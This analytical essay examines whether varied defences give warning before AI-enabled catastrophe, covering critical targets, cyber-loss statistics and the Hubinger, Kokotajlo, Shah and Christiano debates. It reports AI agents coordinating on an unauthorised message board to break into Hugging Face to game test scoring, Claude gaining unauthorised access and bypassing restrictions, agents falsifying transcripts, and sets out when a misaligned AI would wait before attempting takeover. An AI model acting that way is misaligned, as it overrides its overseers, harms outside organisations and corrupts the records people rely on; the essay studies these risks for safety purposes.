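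Sharing also lets a common supplier fix everyone's systems at once, an advantage that the formula with M leaves out. Whitehouse expects people who use reputable online services and automatic updates to receive stronger encryption without doing anything. An AI developer can update a model on its own computers for every customer within hours, although copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers don't change. A supplier's fix raises M, and with it the threshold of the rural clinic that would have taken a year to install a fix by itself.

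How well this works depends on how easily the shared part can be replaced. A browser can change its encryption overnight, but a device with the method built into its hardware may have to be thrown away. NIST (2025) uses the term crypto agility for the ability to replace cryptographic methods in software, hardware and infrastructure without interrupting operations, and notes that the move to post-quantum methods has exposed significant difficulties. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) argues that organisations should build in this ability during that move, because cryptography is developing faster than they are used to.

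A system that sends repairs to every customer at once can also spread mistakes, as CrowdStrike's customers found when a security update crashed their computers. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and to let customers control when they receive them. Staged releases restore some of the variety among machines that a shared supplier removes. If a company sends an update to 1% of machines on Monday, expands to 10% on Tuesday and reaches the rest on Wednesday, a fault that appears within a day affects only 1% of them. But an urgent security fix released on the same schedule leaves 90% of machines open to attack until Wednesday.

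## Harm concentrated in one critical target

The calculations so far have mostly treated every target as equally important. The sceptical argument relies on a similar premise, that no single target carries most of the possible harm. A critical target is one whose failure alone would account for most of that harm. If one exists, the aggregate effect jumps when it fails, even if thresholds vary widely, failures don't spread and no two organisations share software.

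### The largest step in the curve

Each target adds its full weight to the aggregate effect A(c) at its threshold, so when the thresholds all differ, the largest jump in the curve equals the largest weight.

Suppose there are 1,000 targets and one carries 40% of the possible harm. The other 999 share the remaining 60%, or 0.06% each. If the important target has an average threshold, total harm climbs smoothly to about 30%, jumps to 70%, and then climbs smoothly again.

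With a spread of two doublings and capability doubling every six months, harm takes 23 months to go from 10% to 90% of its final size, compared with 31 months if all the targets were equal. Both transitions look gradual by this measure, even though two-fifths of the harm in the first case arrives at once.

A better measure of how well the targets average out is

h = √(Σ wᵢ²)

where the weights add up to 1. With N equal targets, h is 1/√N. When weights are unequal, the typical gap between the actual curve and the smooth one becomes h × √(F(1 − F)). Once half of the thresholds have been crossed, that is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 equal targets. In the example h is 0.40 and the gap is 20 points, about the same as for six equal targets. Adding another thousand small targets would hardly change this as long as the important one kept its 40%.

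### Why large firms do not average out

Gabaix (2011) studied the same problem in business cycles, asking in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* whether fluctuations in individual firms' output can move a whole economy. Economists traditionally held that these fluctuations cancel out. If each firm's output varies by 12% a year, independently of the others, the total output of N equal firms varies by 12% ÷ √N. For a million firms that is 0.012%, far below the roughly 1% fluctuations in actual economies.

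But firm sizes are very unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half as big as the largest, the third-largest is a third as big, and so on. The size of the whole economy is then proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N. This sum grows roughly as ln N, so the largest firm's share and the fluctuations in the total both shrink only as 1/ln N.

If the weights of targets followed Zipf's law exactly, the largest of 1,000 targets would account for 13% of the harm, and the largest of a million would still account for 7%. As measured by h, the million targets would average out about as well as 126 equal ones.

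Gabaix estimates h at 5.3% for American firms in 2008, based on their sales as a share of GDP. Multiplying by 12% gives output fluctuations of 0.63%, about 50 times the figure for a million equal firms, and other economic mechanisms can amplify them to the size of real business cycles. He finds that changes specific to the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in American output growth. Smaller economies depend even more on a few firms, and di Giovanni and Levchenko suggest that this is part of why those economies are more volatile.

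An organisation can also be important without being large. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues show in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) that the rate at which separate shocks average out depends on the network of suppliers and customers. A modest firm that thousands of others cannot work without may matter more than a very large one that they could easily replace.

All this research concerns ordinary changes in output. A firm's share of the economy may greatly overstate or understate the harm an attacker could do through it, so Gabaix's numbers illustrate the mathematics but are not estimates of the weights.

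### When one failure is enough

Adding up the weights assumes that each failure does separate harm, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that shared protection often works differently. His paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasts the usual case, in which people's contributions add up, with cases in which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts.

The village beside the river could be in any of these positions. If every household protects its own house, the damage adds up house by house. If each household instead maintains a stretch of a shared embankment, everyone floods when the water tops the lowest stretch. This is weakest-link harm. And if the village has several pumps, any one of which can keep it dry, it floods only when the last pump fails. In terms of thresholds,

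weakest link: all the harm occurs at c = min θᵢ

all must fail: all the harm occurs at c = max θᵢ

Varied thresholds smooth harm only when it adds up across separate failures. If the harm occurs only when every part fails, or as soon as any one part fails, it arrives in a single jump, and varied thresholds change only the timing. They delay the jump when every part must fail, because the strongest part is likely to be much stronger than average, and bring it forward when one failure is enough.

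For 1,000 thresholds that follow a bell curve, the lowest lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. This is how long before the average threshold the disaster would occur if capability doubled every six months:

| Number of weak points | Distance of the lowest below the mean | Time gained by attackers, spread of 1 doubling | Time gained by attackers, spread of 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
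| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 9 months | 18 months |
| 100 | 2.5 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 19 months | 39 months |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 29 months | 58 months |

Doubling the spread in how hard organisations are to breach doubles the attackers' head start. If all were equally hard to breach, the weakest would be no weaker than the average, and attackers would have no head start. This kind of harm arrives sooner because some organisations are much easier to breach than others, which is the same fact the sceptic relies on.

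The harm is also hard to postpone. Repairing the weakest of the 1,000 points helps only until capability reaches the second-weakest, which on average is about 0.3 standard deviations higher. With a spread of two doublings, the repair delays the harm by three or four months. These figures assume that the bell curve holds far out in its tail, where nobody has much data. A few badly neglected systems could make the real minimum even lower.

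### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial, or harmful in ways people could survive. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear explosion with ordinary materials, so that anyone could have destroyed a city.

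His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks the present world is exposed because states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems or stop small groups from acting in secret, and because people have a very wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

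Variety in people's motives adds to the risk here, because one willing and capable person can cause the harm even if nearly everyone else is harmless. In the earlier illustration, one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction. The chance that at least one capable person is willing is then 1% when 10,000 people have the means, 63% when a million do, and more than 99.99% when ten million do.

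Bostrom's essay also describes a different kind of danger, in which many people each have a reason to do slight damage, as in a much more severe version of global warming. That harm adds up, so differences among the people who cause it could smooth the total.

Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and it is uncertain whether AI will give individuals such a weapon. Someone trying to start a pandemic would still have to complete the physical steps described earlier, and governments could respond with quarantines and vaccines. If overcoming those responses took a dozen separate successes, the harm would no longer depend on the single weakest point. The dispute is partly about how many successes a catastrophe requires, and we cannot infer that number from the variety of the world's defences.

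### How concentrated losses have been

Records of past losses give some idea of how unequal the weights are. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,792 incidents from 2008 to 2020 with known costs. The median malicious data breach cost $530,000, but the mean was about $25 million, 47 times as much, because a few enormous losses pulled it up.

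Researchers describe such records with a tail index, α. For large x, the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means more very large losses. If α is below 1, the distribution has no finite mean. The average of a real record is always finite, but it keeps rising as the record gets longer, because eventually a loss outweighs most of what came before.

Malavasi and colleagues conclude that cyber losses are generally of this type. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two other studies that estimate the index at between 0.6 and 0.7. At an index of 0.65, losses ten times as large are only 4.5 times as rare, so the larger ones do more harm in total. The sum of many such losses is on average about 2.9 times the largest one. The largest incident would therefore account, on average, for more than a third of all the harm, which is close to the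 40% in the example.

Some estimates are less extreme. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) examined complaints about cybercrime, 87% of them about fraud, and its results correspond to an index of about 1.24. At that value, losses ten times as large are 17 times as rare, so small incidents account for more of the total losses. The records differ in which incidents they include. Malavasi and colleagues had to discard about 97% of the incidents in their database because the cost or company details were missing, and the costs of spectacular breaches are presumably more likely to become public.

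A large loss may also come from many victims instead of one important target. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study more than 150 incidents that each hit at least two organisations. They found that incidents with ten times as many victims were five to seven times as rare. From this they estimated that an incident costing about $200 billion should occur once every 206 years on average.

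They find this encouraging because insurers have survived two natural disasters of that size in the past 20 years. They also argue that people limit the worst attacks by reacting to them. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that had heard of other victims switched off their own computers to avoid infection.

The estimate is very uncertain. The standard deviation across the simulations was 621 years, three times the estimate, and the data could not rule out a curve on which the largest incidents are rarer. The estimate also depends on attacks continuing at their 2020 to 2024 rate. If AI made incidents of every size ten times as frequent, a $200 billion loss would occur about every 21 years.

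### One company between patients and insurers

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare shows how much can depend on one little-known company. Change, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between medical providers and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three American patient records. On 12 February, criminals used stolen credentials to enter its systems, and nine days later they encrypted many of those systems.

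Hospitals across the country lost a service regardless of how good their own security was. The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. According to AHA's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, 94% reported financial effects and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. A third said that the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. AHA (2024) told the Senate that one analytics firm had found that the value of claims submitted by its clients, 1,850 hospitals and 250,000 physicians, fell by $6.3 billion in three weeks. Much of that money was delayed rather than lost, but hospitals still had to pay their staff in the meantime.

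The consequences varied among hospitals much more than the timing of the failure did. Hospitals with large cash reserves or a second supplier coped better, while others had to borrow. These differences smoothed the effect somewhat, because hospitals got into trouble at different speeds once the payments stopped.

Change was important but poorly defended, and the criminals did not need advanced AI to attack it. The server they used required only a password, with no second proof of identity. UnitedHealth had made a second proof mandatory across the company, Roll Call (2024) reports, and Change's own experts had been publishing security advice. UnitedHealth's chief executive also admitted that the backup plan was inadequate and that the company had no way to pay providers in the meantime, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Senators blast UnitedHealth CEO for lackluster cybersecurity, monopoly*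 (2024).

### Twenty minutes at Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had much better defences and lost far more. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion, most of it within about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it.

The attackers spent five months preparing. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that an engineer downloaded a tampered program in June. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached one of these colleagues, who was looking for a new job. They put him through several rounds of interviews at a fake company and gave him a coding test that contained malicious software. They then used his computer and one of Binance's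 internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, saw no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack themselves, but suspects from its speed that the thieves used AI to improve their methods.

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts the year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks at $8.74 billion by early November. The Binance theft accounts for about 73% of that, and all the other hacks together for about $2.4 billion. A chart of cumulative losses would have climbed for ten months and then more than tripled in one evening.

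Losses were already concentrated in 2025, when the three largest hacks made up 69% of what thieves stole from cryptocurrency services and the largest was more than 1,000 times the size of the median one (Payment Expert, 2025). TRM Labs attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea, and five of them brought in 71% of the money.

Binance's customers suffered much less than the size of the theft suggests. Freezes by other companies and later interceptions had stopped about $2.85 billion of the stolen coins by 3 November. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance had also replaced 98% of the affected assets by the end of October. The company promised to cover all customer losses. The theft took only 20 minutes, but reserves prevented a collapse. If they had been smaller, the theft could have ruined millions of people.

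### Power grids, payment systems and AI developers

Neither attack came close to devastating a country. Researchers have looked for targets where an attack could do more harm, and electricity is a common candidate because almost everything else depends on it. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined attackers damaging 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaving 93 million people without power. They estimated that this would cost the economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

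Such scenarios depend heavily on their assumptions. Henderson and colleagues note that estimated losses from extreme cyberattacks have ranged from 0.2% to 2% of GDP, and that a study applying one method to six scenarios found losses of only $0.7 billion to $35 billion. If the lower figures are right, few cyberattacks on a single target would come close to being catastrophes by Bostrom's standard.

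Payment systems are concentrated too. The economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee modelled an attack on the network through which American banks send one another large payments. If any one of the five most active banks could not send payments, 38% of the network would be affected on average, because other banks would run short without the money they expected. The figure measures disruption to the banking network, not total harm to society, but it shows that a step of about 40% is a plausible example.

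AI developers are a less familiar kind of critical target. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's monitoring or permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attempt this, including bribing employees and breaking into the computers that store the file. A thief needs only one of these methods to work. If the difficulty of the methods followed a bell curve, the easiest would be about 2.1 standard deviations below the average. If several developers had similar models, the thief could also choose the one with the worst security.

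A developer could also lose control of its computers to its own model. Bensinger's general represents this case, which worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. If the model could then take over much else, most of the possible harm would depend on a single threshold.

### Better defences and divided weights

A sceptic can reply that important targets usually have better defences. A central bank spends more on security than a dental practice, so the practice should fall first. The earlier example shows what this would achieve. In each row of the table, one of 1,000 targets carries 40% of the harm, the spread is two doublings, and capability doubles every six months:

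| Threshold of the important target | Total harm just before it falls | Total harm just after | Time since a tenth of the other targets had fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 standard deviations below the mean | 6% | 46% | None |
| At the mean | 30% | 70% | 15 months |
| 1.28 above | 54% | 94% | 31 months |
| 2 above | 59% | 99% | 39 months |

Strong defences give people years to see weaker organisations fall, but they do not make the curve smoother, because the step is 40 percentage points in every row. The reply therefore supports the sceptic's conclusion about warning, provided that people heed the warning, but not the conclusion that effects rise gradually.

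The history of cryptocurrency theft partly fits the reply. The group the FBI blames for the Binance theft had already stolen $1.5 billion from a smaller exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Roberts thinks cryptocurrency companies typically have excellent security, and Binance, the largest exchange, held out longer than several others.

But valuable targets also attract more effort. A thief with a 1% chance of stealing $6.3 billion can justify spending up to $63 million on the attempt, by the break-even rule V > k/p. Few criminals would spend five months staging interviews to rob a small target such as a dental practice. A large organisation also has more employees to deceive and more computers to break into, and often only one of them has to fail, so its defences must be better than average just to make up for this.

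A sceptic could also point to backups, which can work in two ways. If four separate companies replace the one that carries 40% of the harm, and each serves a quarter of its customers, the largest step falls from 40% to 10%. The targets then average out about as well as 25 equal ones, instead of six. If each of the four companies could instead serve all the customers by itself, the harm occurs only when the last one fails. This is about a year later than the average company fails in the illustration, but the harm still arrives in a single step of 40%. Neither arrangement helps if the four companies run the same vulnerable software.

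The owner of a critical target can't be counted on to arrange this, because much of the harm may fall on others. UnitedHealth had reason to protect its own revenue, but hospitals and patients bore much of the harm from its failure. The attackers' gain, a $22 million ransom, was also a poor measure of that harm. A target can be too dull to attract much investment in security, yet profitable to attack and essential to people who have never heard of it. Such a target belongs in the top row of the table, where half of the eventual harm arrives almost without warning.

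The reply also fails when the critical target differs in kind from those that fell earlier. The table places all the targets on one scale of capability, which treats the dental practice as an easier version of the central bank. A power station may be a different problem. An attacker who can steal passwords from thousands of offices still has to understand the equipment that controls turbines, much as early tractors could not work in a cornfield however many wheat farms had bought them. If an AI system gained the ability to understand that equipment in one release, the order in which offices had fallen would not help predict when power stations would fall. Records of past attacks include few such cases. Of the 3,792 losses that Malavasi and colleagues studied, only six involved industrial controls, the category that includes power plants and electrical grids.

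## Whether small early failures warn of a large one

Engineers can learn a lot from failures that stop short of catastrophe. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use this example to show what learning from failure requires, and argue that AI developers are nowhere near able to do it.

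The sceptic expects variety among targets to provide similar lessons about AI, because the weakest targets fall first and their failures reveal the danger while most others still hold. If thresholds have a spread of two doublings and capability doubles every six months, about 15 months pass between the fall of the weakest tenth and the fall of half. In that time, investigators can work out how the early attacks succeeded, and everyone else can prepare.

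Relying on small early failures to warn of a large one assumes that attackers breach targets soon after they become able to. If they can breach a target but choose not to, nobody sees a failure, and the target looks safe.

### Similar systems that fail together

In 2020 Evan Hubinger argued that people would probably get no warning of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system with goals of its own behaves well so that its developers will trust and deploy it. He expected the most advanced systems to be very alike, because training is so expensive that most organisations would use copies of the first one. Competitors would imitate its design rather than risk an expensive failure, and developers would use each system to build the next. Nearly all of these systems would therefore be aligned, or nearly all would be misaligned. If they were misaligned, they could wait and then turn on people at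 the same time, leaving no chance to recover.

None of this requires fast progress. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that many organisations would develop AI slowly and continuously and still end up with systems that were basically alike.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that one should almost always ask in what respect the systems are homogeneous. He expected them to share algorithms but differ in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job, and he thought alignment would depend heavily on that training. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly directs it to a task it can already do and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. The evidence that leading models make similar mistakes doesn't settle this disagreement, because models with different goals can still make the same mistake.

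Shah also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily. Humans are very alike and still fail to coordinate, and even identical copies can come into conflict if each wants something for itself.

His main objection was that Hubinger's scenario requires a jump in what the AI systems can do as a group, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. The usual arguments against jumps in a single system's abilities also apply to the group. If deception improves gradually, some systems should try it while they are still bad at it, and get caught. A system that expects its developers to replace it might also try a plan it knows will probably fail. Hubinger thought similarity among the systems made both kinds of failure less likely, because a coordinated plan is harder to bungle and because a system loses little by being replaced if its successor has the same goals.

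The chance of an early warning depends on variety among AI systems as well as among their targets. Suppose that 300 misaligned systems each have a 1% chance of acting too early. The chance that at least one does so is 95% if they decide independently, but only 1% if they are copies that all reach the same decision.

### An attacker that chooses its moment

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also took part in the exchange, argued that there could be no warnings even if AI abilities improve gradually rather than in a jump. He distinguished the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to know whether a takeover would succeed. If an AI system can deceive people and judge its chances before it can take over, it will not try until it is likely to win, so the first attempt will probably succeed. He compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who plan one keep quiet until enough of the crew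 is on their side, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one.

In the earlier formula for the aggregate effect, target i fails when capability reaches θᵢ. With an attacker that waits until capability reaches some level s, it fails at

c = max(θᵢ, s)

Every target with a threshold below s therefore falls at the same moment. If s is the average threshold, half of the targets fall together, and if s is one standard deviation higher, 84% do. The defences are still as varied, but the variety no longer spreads out the harm. The threshold at which a target actually fails depends partly on the attacker's choice, so nobody can determine it by studying the target alone.

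A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let p be the chance of success now, q the chance of success later, and h the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime, for instance because developers replace the system or a rival acts first. If a failed attempt is no worse for the attacker than a lost opportunity, it does better to wait when

(1 − h) × q > p

Suppose an attempt would succeed 20% of the time now and 90% of the time next year. If waiting carries a 10% chance of losing the opportunity, it gives the attacker an 81% chance of success, so the attacker waits. If the chance of losing the opportunity is 80%, waiting gives only an 18% chance of success, so the attacker acts now. Such an attempt fails four times out of five, and a failure serves as a warning if people notice it.

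Warnings therefore come from attackers that are in a hurry or that overestimate their chances. Hubinger's argument implies that similar systems have less reason to hurry, and Kokotajlo's implies that they will judge their chances well. Developers can make waiting riskier for a model by replacing models often, but this works only if the new models do not share the old ones' goals. It may also provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

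Shah accepted that the first attempt by an AI system to take over the world might succeed, but thought this mattered little for predicting the future, because he expected plenty of lesser warnings. People constantly deceive one another without waiting until they can seize power, and he saw no reason for AI systems to be different. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system that tricked a chief executive out of the company's money would risk being shut down, so AI systems would often have reason to hold back from smaller crimes too.

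Shah later quantified his expectations. He assumed that progress involves no jumps and that the problem is still unsolved when AI systems capable of deliberately causing each kind of damage are doing a significant amount of work.

| Kind of warning | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, mostly lost trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would disapprove | 95% |
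| Harm comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | A system blows up a building after hiding its plan from its users | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

The disagreement was partly about which of these events would change anyone's behaviour. Kokotajlo expected small incidents to make institutions only moderately more careful. Shah thought even a laboratory discovery could change behaviour if it convinced experts, who could then persuade politicians. Hubinger reserved the term "warning shot" for obvious harm in the real world, so he would not have counted a laboratory discovery as one.

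### Repairs that remove the warnings

Responding well to small failures may also make later ones harder to anticipate. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a hypothetical society that relies on AI systems for much of its business, policing and government. Some of these systems seek influence for its own sake, and at first they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company runs off with the money, or a police system resists being switched off. People understand the general problem but cannot tell how large it is, and the remedies are expensive.

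If people deal well with the small failures, Christiano writes, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". In his scenario, society eventually depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to keep behaving well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off the first failures, which spread to other systems in what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure.

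Repairs can make the incident record misleading because they leave the most cautious systems in place. Suppose that 100 AI systems are misaligned. Ninety of them misbehave whenever they see a small gain, and the other ten do so only when they expect to get away with it permanently. If developers find and remove the first 90, incidents fall to zero but the ten most patient systems remain. Removing the 90 is real progress, but someone judging by the incident record could conclude that no misaligned systems are left.

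In response to Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another. Every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover, but this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai, another reader, answered that coups can come in waves without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as companies are now, and fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries.

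A later reader argued that rivalry would make AI systems act early. The first to move may gain an advantage over the others, so some would move before the group was ready and alert people to the danger. In the waiting formula, rivals raise h. Rivalry is the best reason to expect medium-sized warnings, but it applies only if the systems have different goals, so the dispute again depends on how alike they are. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

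### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep most of these agents offline and separate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

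The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI had missed several smaller warnings. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on the agents' message board to 12 May. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software they were using to communicate. By 8 July OpenAI's security team had closed some gaps and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase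 the messages. The agents set up a new board the same day and began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. This sequence is much like the series of local patches that Bensinger predicted.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then most of the attack was over. METR reports that it wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not determine.

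The agents were patient in some ways, such as holding off when one of them asked for time to prepare its next step, but they judged their own situation poorly. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did nothing for their scores. In this case, the agents could break into a well-known company before they could judge whether doing so was worthwhile, and abilities that develop in that order produce warnings.

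However, this is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had impossible tasks and runs that would soon end, so they had little to gain by waiting. A system with long-term aims would have more to gain.

The weakest targets also did not fall first, because the order depended on the agents' goals as well as on the strength of the defences. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held useful information, and they broke into the computers of a leading AI developer, arguably a critical target.

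OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." In response, it quarantined the model most responsible, delayed training runs and the release of its Astra model, tightened the isolation of its test systems, and put more computing power into monitoring what models write as they reason. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

### Late discoveries at Anthropic

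Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth case among them in August. The fourth case dated from January, and if someone had noticed it then, developers would have had a warning about four months before OpenAI's agents left their first message.

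The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. Because the four incidents share this cause, they are closer to one warning than to four separate ones.

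Anthropic has since made such events harder to miss. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed some less serious events. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

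These incidents support Shah's prediction that small warnings would be common. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents give less reason to expect that people will notice such warnings in time, because in several cases the evidence sat for weeks or months in records that nobody had read or understood.

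### How people misread early harm

The weakest targets give the least informative warnings, because they are the most likely to fail even without AI. Suppose that ordinary criminals have a 10% chance of breaching a poorly defended clinic in a given year, and that AI raises this to 20%. A breach is then only twice as likely if the criminals have AI, and an investigator who finds an old, unpatched server will reasonably blame the server. For a well-defended bank, AI might raise the chance from 0.1% to 2%. A breach there is twenty times as likely with AI, so it is much stronger evidence that the criminals have AI, but it also comes later and does more harm.

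Good records can make up for much of this. Investigators learn little from one breached clinic, but they would easily notice a rise from 100 to 200 breaches a year among 1,000 clinics if someone were keeping count. METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

People may also blame the wrong feature of the AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that humanity survives to involve a fairly weak AI, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson about stronger ones. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that the danger was misuse and that they should hurry to build AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers might conclude that smarter models would be safer because they would detect the trick.

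Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that small harms are a poor measure of large ones, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Recovery can also be misleading, as it was with the Caribbean reefs.

Gradual change also gives people time to get used to it. If incidents increase by 10% a month, each month looks much like the last, but the number triples in a year. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction to AI systems that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests as a "collective shrug". When AI systems broke into real companies in 2026, the response was stronger, at least from the developers involved.

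Even a large shock may not lead to the obvious reform. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks before COVID, and that scientists still debate whether one started the pandemic. Yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued in much of the world in 2025. They conclude that a warning helps most when people have already prepared a response to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

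### Warning time minus response time

Whether a warning is usable comes down to a subtraction:

margin = warning time − response time

Warning time is the time between the first visible sign of a danger and the serious harm. Response time starts at the same moment and includes noticing the sign, understanding it, agreeing on a remedy and putting it in place. If response time is longer than warning time, the remedy arrives too late, however gradual the change was.

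In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents sent their first message 60 days before they first ran code on the company's servers. OpenAI began stopping the tests 68 days after that message, so the margin was minus eight days. OpenAI spent almost all of its response time noticing and understanding the problem, since it began stopping the tests the same day it recognised it. If the team that saw the messages in late May had understood them and got the agents stopped, the margin would have been about six weeks.

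For attacks on many targets, the thresholds give a rough estimate. Suppose that people recognise the danger once a tenth of targets have fallen, that serious harm begins when half have fallen, and that a response takes a year. The warning time is then 1.28 × σ ÷ r, or half of the transition time:

| Spread of thresholds | Margin, doubling every 6 months | Margin, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
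| 1 doubling | −4 months | −8 months |
| 2 doublings | +3 months | −4 months |
| 4 doublings | +19 months | +3 months |

With a spread of two doublings, the warning lasts less than eight months at the faster pace, so people would have to cut the response time by a third or more. They could do this, for example, by testing repairs and agreeing in advance on what would justify stopping a system. They could also slow capability growth. OpenAI now says it will pace capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up.

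If an attacker waits until it can win, the first visible harm is the serious one, and the warning time is zero. Useful warning must then come from signs that appear before an attack. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the July break-in, it found that its agents had increasingly probed forbidden parts of their surroundings during an earlier training run. Someone reading those records at the time could have seen the trend before any outside company was harmed. But agents can tamper with such records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.
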